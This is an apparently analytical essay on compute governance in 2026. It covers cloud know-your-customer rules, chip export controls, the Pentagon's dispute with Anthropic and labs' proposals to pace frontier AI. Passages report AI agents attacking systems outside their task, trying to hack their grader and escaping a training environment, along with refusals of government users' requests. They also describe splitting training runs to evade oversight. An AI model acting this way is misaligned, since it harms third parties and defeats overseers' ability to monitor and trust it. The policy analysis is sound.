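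A cloud bill also includes experiments, failed runs and idle time. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much compute as the final training run needs. A bill is therefore a poor measure of the compute used to train any one model, but a better guide to who is doing frontier research. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the US threshold of 10^26 operations, but the $5 billion of short-term compute it used in one quarter would pay for more than 20 runs of that size at the November price of an H100. A KYC rule based on total purchases would easily have identified Anthropic.

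### The comparison with banking

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the checks would begin at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, an amount that would now cost about $44 million to rent. The provider would set alerts for when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before the customer crossed it, the provider would verify the customer's company registration, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, and ask what the compute was for. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

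The provider would report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding or a request for much more compute than today's best models need. The government would review the threshold regularly and could raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with financial-crime rules, which include identity checks. Egan and Heim expect a know-your-customer scheme for cloud computing to cost far less because it would cover only a few providers and customers. Few customers would be borderline cases, since most use either far less compute than the scheme's threshold or far more.

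Banking also shows that a rule may achieve little until regulators enforce it. American regulators largely ignored breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, so some customers split their money into smaller transactions, which is known as structuring.

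A developer could hide the size of a training run by splitting it among cloud providers. It could rent 29,000 H100s from one provider for 25 days, save a checkpoint, and continue with three others in turn. Each provider would see only a quarter of a 10^26-FLOP run. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor the rate of use as well as the total, since 29,000 linked chips are conspicuous even for 25 days. Providers could also compare customer lists, using cryptography that reveals only the names they have in common. They might need legal protection to do this, because American antitrust law can restrict what competitors tell one another.

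The comparison with banking is weaker in one respect, because a cloud provider's bill can be the same for a dangerous training run as for a harmless one. A bank's records can be evidence of money laundering because the transactions are part of the crime.

### The American attempt at a rule

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. This was the first American order on the subject, and it was aimed at hackers. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, cloud companies would also have to report any foreign customer that used their services to train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations.

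The Commerce Department combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American providers would have had to check all their foreign customers, however small, and make sure that their foreign resellers did too. The department could also have imposed "special measures", such as banning a customer or a whole country from American cloud services, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Heim and colleagues point out that this power covered only malicious hacking, so it wouldn't have let the government stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model. It also didn't apply to American customers.

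Cloud companies objected to the proposal, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, argued that its definition of a cloud service had no coherent scope and that its standards for identity checks were too vague. The proposal then seems to have stalled. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an automated index entry, lists no final rule. The end of Biden's order in January 2025 removed the basis for the AI reports, but not for the identity checks.

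The US government returned to know-your-customer rules for cloud computing because of China. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power wasn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that it couldn't buy.

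A new rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence if they know that their advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" compute as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months.

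Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Those abroad must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule adds together the chips in linked data centres, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a large rental into smaller ones. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several data centres that aren't linked.

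This is in effect a know-your-customer rule, because a data centre must know who owns its customers to tell whether it needs a licence. But it selects customers by nationality rather than by how careful they are. A careless American start-up could rent 100,000 chips without triggering the rule, and a Chinese laboratory might be refused 1,000 however careful it is.

The House had also passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access, and ABC News lists several related proposals in the Senate. In June 2026, two other representatives introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report to Commerce suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

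California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity and purpose of any customer that bought enough compute to train a model the bill covered. Operators would also have needed to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which became law a year later, put its duties on developers rather than cluster operators.

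### Rules elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act also regulates companies that supply models and doesn't require cloud companies to identify customers who train models. Under a separate energy law, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their installed power and energy use. That would cover a site with roughly 400 H100s, so European governments can learn where the large sites are, but not who rents them.

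China's Cybersecurity Law has required companies to check users' real identities for services such as internet access and messaging since 2017. The law helps the authorities trace people and wasn't designed to find large training runs. When Egan and Heim reviewed other governments' positions in 2023, Japan saw no need for more AI regulation, and Britain was wary of burdening companies. Egan and Heim expected Japan to be more interested in a know-your-customer scheme for national security than for public safety.

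### Developers that own their clusters

The most obvious gap in a KYC scheme is developers with their own clusters, such as Google and SpaceX, because no outside provider checks their identity or issues invoices showing how much compute they used.

Heim and colleagues propose that when a company uses its own large cluster, its data-centre division should keep the same records and report the same training runs as it would for a customer. They recognise that the division could collude with the rest of the company, so they suggest inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and a registry of chip sales. They also suggest licensing providers, which could lose their licences for false reporting. Biden's executive order took a first step by briefly requiring companies to report the location and total computing power of their largest clusters.

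These measures could work, but the government would then be inspecting the developer directly, without the advantage of an independent witness. A scheme that covered only rented compute would give developers another reason to build their own clusters, which only the richest can afford.

### Providers that invest in the labs

Cloud providers aren't always independent of the labs that rent from them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own stakes in some of these labs, so they could lose money by reporting a violation or cutting a lab off. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because the provider and the lab both profit when the lab advances quickly.

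A provider that competes with a customer, as Google and SpaceX do with Anthropic, could instead gain by reporting that customer for a doubtful violation. Heim and colleagues propose rules to keep providers independent enough of their customers, and possibly antitrust action against the closest partnerships. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024.

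The provider's conflict of interest matters less for some roles than for others. A provider would find it hard to falsify chip-hours, because the same numbers determine its revenue and its customer's costs, and auditors examine both. It could much more easily decide that a suspicious pattern of use wasn't worth investigating. A good scheme would therefore require providers to report a few simple facts, such as customers' names and chip-hours, and leave the judgements to a regulator.

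For the same reason, it matters whether oversight rests on law or on a company's discretion. Heim and colleagues note that providers could put safety conditions in their terms of service and enforce them themselves. That would be quicker than legislation, and it might be the only check on a lab in a country with no AI law. But a provider could ignore a partner's violation or punish a rival's. The record of infrastructure companies that dropped websites also suggests that publicity would often decide which customers a provider acted against. The Cloud Security Act would leave providers much of this discretion, since they could choose which suspicions to report.

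If reporting were a legal duty, every provider would have to report the same things, and a lab could challenge a decision in court. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer may use large amounts of compute, and a process for appeals. They add that the United States would need new legislation. The government's emergency powers reach only foreign customers, and the law that Biden used for American developers lets it demand information but not stop a training run.

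Officials can also use their discretion badly. The Singapore company Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to protect relations with China. The government had identified Megaspeed long before, so the delay wasn't a failure of KYC.

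### Moving to another provider or country

A developer that dislikes one country's rules can rent chips in another without moving its staff, but its choice of country is limited. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins, maps where the largest cloud companies offered AI chips to the public. It divides countries into those with chips suited to training, those with chips better suited to running finished models, and those with no public cloud AI chips.

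This concentration helps a KYC scheme, because a few governments could cover most of the places where a developer might rent a large cluster. But it leaves most governments with little say over how the scheme works. The map covers only public cloud services, not private clusters like SpaceX's, and data centres have spread quickly since 2024.

Which governments can regulate a cloud company depends on where it is based as well as where its chips are. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres large enough for a big training run, though only a minority held AI chips. American technology companies owned most of them, so an American law could reach many sites abroad, but it could also conflict with local laws. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans'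 privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's country, which would share some information with the American government.

Foreign customers might still leave American providers if they feared surveillance. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services partly for this reason. They argued that rented compute gives the United States more control than exported chips do, since a provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time. If a customer moves to a foreign provider or to Chinese chips, the American provider can no longer see its usage.

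For the long term, both groups of researchers propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The task force publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards, and banks elsewhere check customers from those countries more carefully. But governments agree less about AI than about organised crime, and some might keep their rules loose to attract data centres, much as Ireland attracted companies with low taxes.

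Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. The November 2026 rule is a partial step towards this. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having a higher risk of diversion. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters file monthly reports, and that the US government may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

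The threat is credible as long as buyers have few alternatives to American chips. Huawei can't yet meet demand in China, let alone supply data centres in Malaysia or Brazil. If it starts exporting large numbers of chips, those countries could offer cloud services outside the American rules, and developers could use them to avoid checks.

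## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The chip rules of November 2026 use American control of compute against foreign developers. Earlier that year, the US government pressured an American developer, Anthropic, partly by threatening the companies that trade with it. A government that can easily supervise a few large developers may also be able to push them to drop their safety limits, and the dispute with Anthropic is a test of whether it can.

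### Two limits on Claude

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely uncontested history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for the military to allow offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

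That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Dario Amodei replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law predated what AI now makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused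 on 26 February.

### What officials ordered

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that "no contractor, supplier, or partner that does business with the United States military" could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Under that wording, a company that sold office software to the army could not rent servers to Anthropic.

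The formal notice, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic's products from the department's own systems and from contractors' work on them. That week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered Claude only when they used it as a direct part of a contract with the department.

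The department had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| Action | What it required | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | California court ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors end all business with Anthropic | Same ruling; the government concedes that no statute allowed it |
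| Designation under a 2010 defence law | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | Same ruling |
| Designation under a 2018 procurement law | Excludes Claude from the department's supply chain | Appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The three largest cloud companies followed the narrow version of the designation. According to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*, Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon also kept Claude available outside defence projects.

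### Was Anthropic's compute at risk?

Taken literally, Hegseth's post threatened Anthropic's access to compute. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's main suppliers, also sell cloud services to the military. If both had complied, Anthropic would have had to replace them during a severe chip shortage.

No supplier is known to have cut Anthropic off. The post was in force for 27 days before Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked it on 26 March, along with Trump's order and one of the two designations. She recorded damage to Anthropic's sales. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, which would have made compute harder to pay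 for.

Suppliers then committed more compute to Anthropic, although the second designation remained in force. SpaceX, a major military contractor, rented Anthropic the Colossus 1 cluster in May. In July the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed a twenty-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That could power about ten of the 29,000-chip clusters in the opening example.

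Lin's order protected the companies that made these deals, so the deals don't show that the threat was empty. A government lawyer had refused to agree to a ban on enforcing Hegseth's post, saying that the department would "take action as needed". Lin also pointed out that the department could enforce it quietly, by not giving new contracts to companies that disobeyed. A cloud company that lost a contract this way might never be able to prove why.

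### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The most important claim was that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government could still have defeated this claim by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

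Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the department's justification, a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had worked under the same two limits for two years, and in that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and recorded no supply-chain concern. It first threatened the designation after the argument became public.

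The memo's main technical claim also failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department is running it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's AI.

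Officials hadn't acted as if they feared sabotage either. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the military needed Claude. The day after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newest model, Mythos.

Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. She held that the 2010 law deals with covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The department had also skipped required steps, such as explaining to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work. But she stressed that the department remained free to choose a different AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government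 was expected to appeal.

A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Lin had no jurisdiction over the designation under the 2018 law, because Congress had assigned challenges under that law to the federal appeals court in Washington.

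### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk. The 2018 law is broader than the one Lin considered because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use.

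Katsas reasoned that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. He rejected the free-speech claim because, in his view, the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on its support for AI regulation. He also found the procedure fair, since the department told Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

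The two courts drew very different conclusions from similar facts. Lin examined one case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which Claude had refused requests. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. On the overseas operation, she found only that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use while talking with a software supplier. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

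The appeals judges were also more willing to defer to the military. In April the same panel had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling, disagreeing with the majority over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

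On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

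In the meantime, contractors can't use Claude on defence contracts, though they can use it for other work. Some may drop it altogether to be safe. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider doing so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's case is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut the military's budget, but neither chooses the head of an AI company. If only three companies make the best models, they could decide through their terms of service what an army may do. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack may not have time for that. The Pentagon says it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the disputed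 purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On this view, the dispute was over who decides how the military uses AI, and an AI company should not make that decision, just as a missile maker doesn't choose targets.

This is a good reason for the military to buy its AI elsewhere. Anthropic accepts that the military may do so. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The argument also gives some support to keeping Claude out of contractors' work on military systems, since the military might otherwise depend on Claude indirectly. It doesn't justify barring those contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

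Critics see that wider ban as proof that a government can use the concentrated supply of compute to punish a developer for its safety limits. The compute barrier makes the threat of such punishment more powerful, because several of the few companies that can host a frontier developer are military contractors. Even an unlawful threat can work if suppliers give in before a court can act. Amazon dropped WikiLeaks within days of a call from a senator's staff. It stood by Anthropic, but it had billions of dollars invested in the company and might not have done the same for a smaller lab.

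A government has the most power over a developer that it can replace and that can't replace its own suppliers. Having few developers therefore gives each of them some protection, because the government can't easily replace the best ones. Officials kept seeking access to Mythos while calling Anthropic a danger, and news reports in April said the National Security Agency was already using it. But Anthropic's refusal limited only what the military could do with Claude, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. As the coup analysis suggested, one company's refusal is a weak check unless its rivals refuse too.

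The episode is poor evidence that government power over an AI company leads to good oversight. Officials knew which company to pressure and had several ways to hurt it, yet they misunderstood how much control it had over its own model, and it took a lawsuit to correct them. They also used their power to remove safety limits rather than add them. A law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would do more for oversight, because it would bind the military whichever company supplied the AI, and elected legislators would write it.

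## The 2026 attempts to slow the frontier by agreement

A lab that keeps a safety limit alone can lose business to a rival that doesn't, as Anthropic did at the Pentagon. In Gan's race model, a common speed rule for three labs cut the risk of catastrophe far more than removing one lab. Defenders of the compute barrier expect a few developers to agree on such a rule more easily than many would. In the second half of 2026, the leaders of the largest American labs began trying to agree on one.

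### Amodei's argument for pacing

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time to slow down had come. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because labs were using it to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. They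 did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these behaviours. He believes they could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities.

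By pacing, Amodei means that labs keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the evaluation group METR, roughly the access an employee has. The team checks that the lab keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines how the lab trains its models as well as the finished models.
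- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once and asked governments to require it of other labs. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that he agreed on the need for pacing and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk also responded favourably.

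### Two voluntary agreements

Less than three weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that frontier developers should set up:

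- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Such meetings are much easier to arrange among six companies than among sixty. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, and the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the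 companies were accepting responsibility.

Basu also describes a New York Times report from the same day alleging that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, a company can fail to act on a danger that its own people have noticed. The accord's board committee is meant to prevent this, but nobody outside the company can make the committee act.

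The second agreement had more members but was no stricter. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had both signed the White House accord, so even the moral obligations under the two agreements apply to different groups of frontier developers.

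### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, with Democrats about to take control of Congress, Amodei published a sequel that asked for legislation. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants:

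- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic now gives voluntarily would become a legal duty for all frontier companies.
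- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve future models.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These principles go further than Amodei's position in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block a model's deployment after mandatory tests. The November principles also cover training and internal use, so a lab couldn't avoid them by not releasing its best model.

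The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. The wait gives evaluators time to study a new model before it influences the next one. He wants to prevent models from building their own successors without people understanding or intervening, but he doesn't want to forbid routine uses of AI that labs have long relied on, such as filtering data.

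Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. It is doubtful that Congress will pass such a law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto new AI regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

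### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

They suggest measuring a model by its perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For each token in a test text, one looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With N tokens and probabilities p₁ to p_N,

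loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a guess among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Labs divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison would need the same test text and an adjustment for the different tokens.

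Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute as the basis for a limit. If a lab trains an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model falls further below a FLOP threshold, but its perplexity stays the same. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers perplexity for this reason. The training figures that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December show how much this efficiency now matters.

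Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements back to GPT-3.5, although he recognised that they would show competitors where the company stood. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that crossed it. OpenAI said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

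### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

One problem with limiting loss is that it measures only pretraining. Labs then improve a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and successful work, and loss doesn't reflect this improvement. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports examples that use Anthropic's own overall capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

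Second, a lab could stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training in ways that made its loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage labs to work more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

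The first objection is the most damaging, because a measure that ranks models in the wrong order can't show which one needs stronger safeguards. The objection about cheating is less specific to perplexity, since a lab could also train a model to do badly on a capability test. Embedded evaluators who could see the training process might catch either kind of cheating. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

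Both companies have a stake in the choice, because a limit on loss would first bind the lab with the best pretraining, and a limit on finished models would first bind the lab with the best products. Even so, two fierce competitors published figures they had kept secret and argued about them in public, which is a better sign for coordination than either proposal. Agreeing on a number may be much harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all frontier developers to pace AI together.

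### Promises and changes in behaviour

The labs mostly made statements and promises in these months. The table separates these from actions the labs say they have taken.

| Step | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab employees' statement, July | Statement | Asks for tools to slow down; commits no company to slowing |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposal | No limit chosen |
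| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | No legal force and no limit on pace |
| Paris Call | Voluntary commitment | No deadlines |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Voluntary commitment, as an experiment | Applies after training each model that advances the frontier |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Reported action | Work has begun, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Reported action | Known from OpenAI's own account |
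| Anthropic's delay of its next model | Reported action | Known from Anthropic's own account |
| Published loss curves | Public action | Anyone can see the figures, but not check them |

OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its strongest models because an agent had escaped from a training environment. Constantin reports that the company described the competitive disadvantage as real. Anthropic says it postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

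If these accounts are right, two leading labs each slowed down somewhat without a binding promise from the other, which is more restraint than the simplest race models predict. But OpenAI was responding to its own accident and Anthropic decided alone, so neither delay is evidence of an agreement to slow down.

The delays also did little to postpone dangerous capabilities, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used. Its model gives these median estimates, all with wide uncertainty:

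| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving algorithms and existing models while one training run is delayed. So Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a company can lose much of its lead over competitors through a delay that gives safety researchers hardly any extra time.

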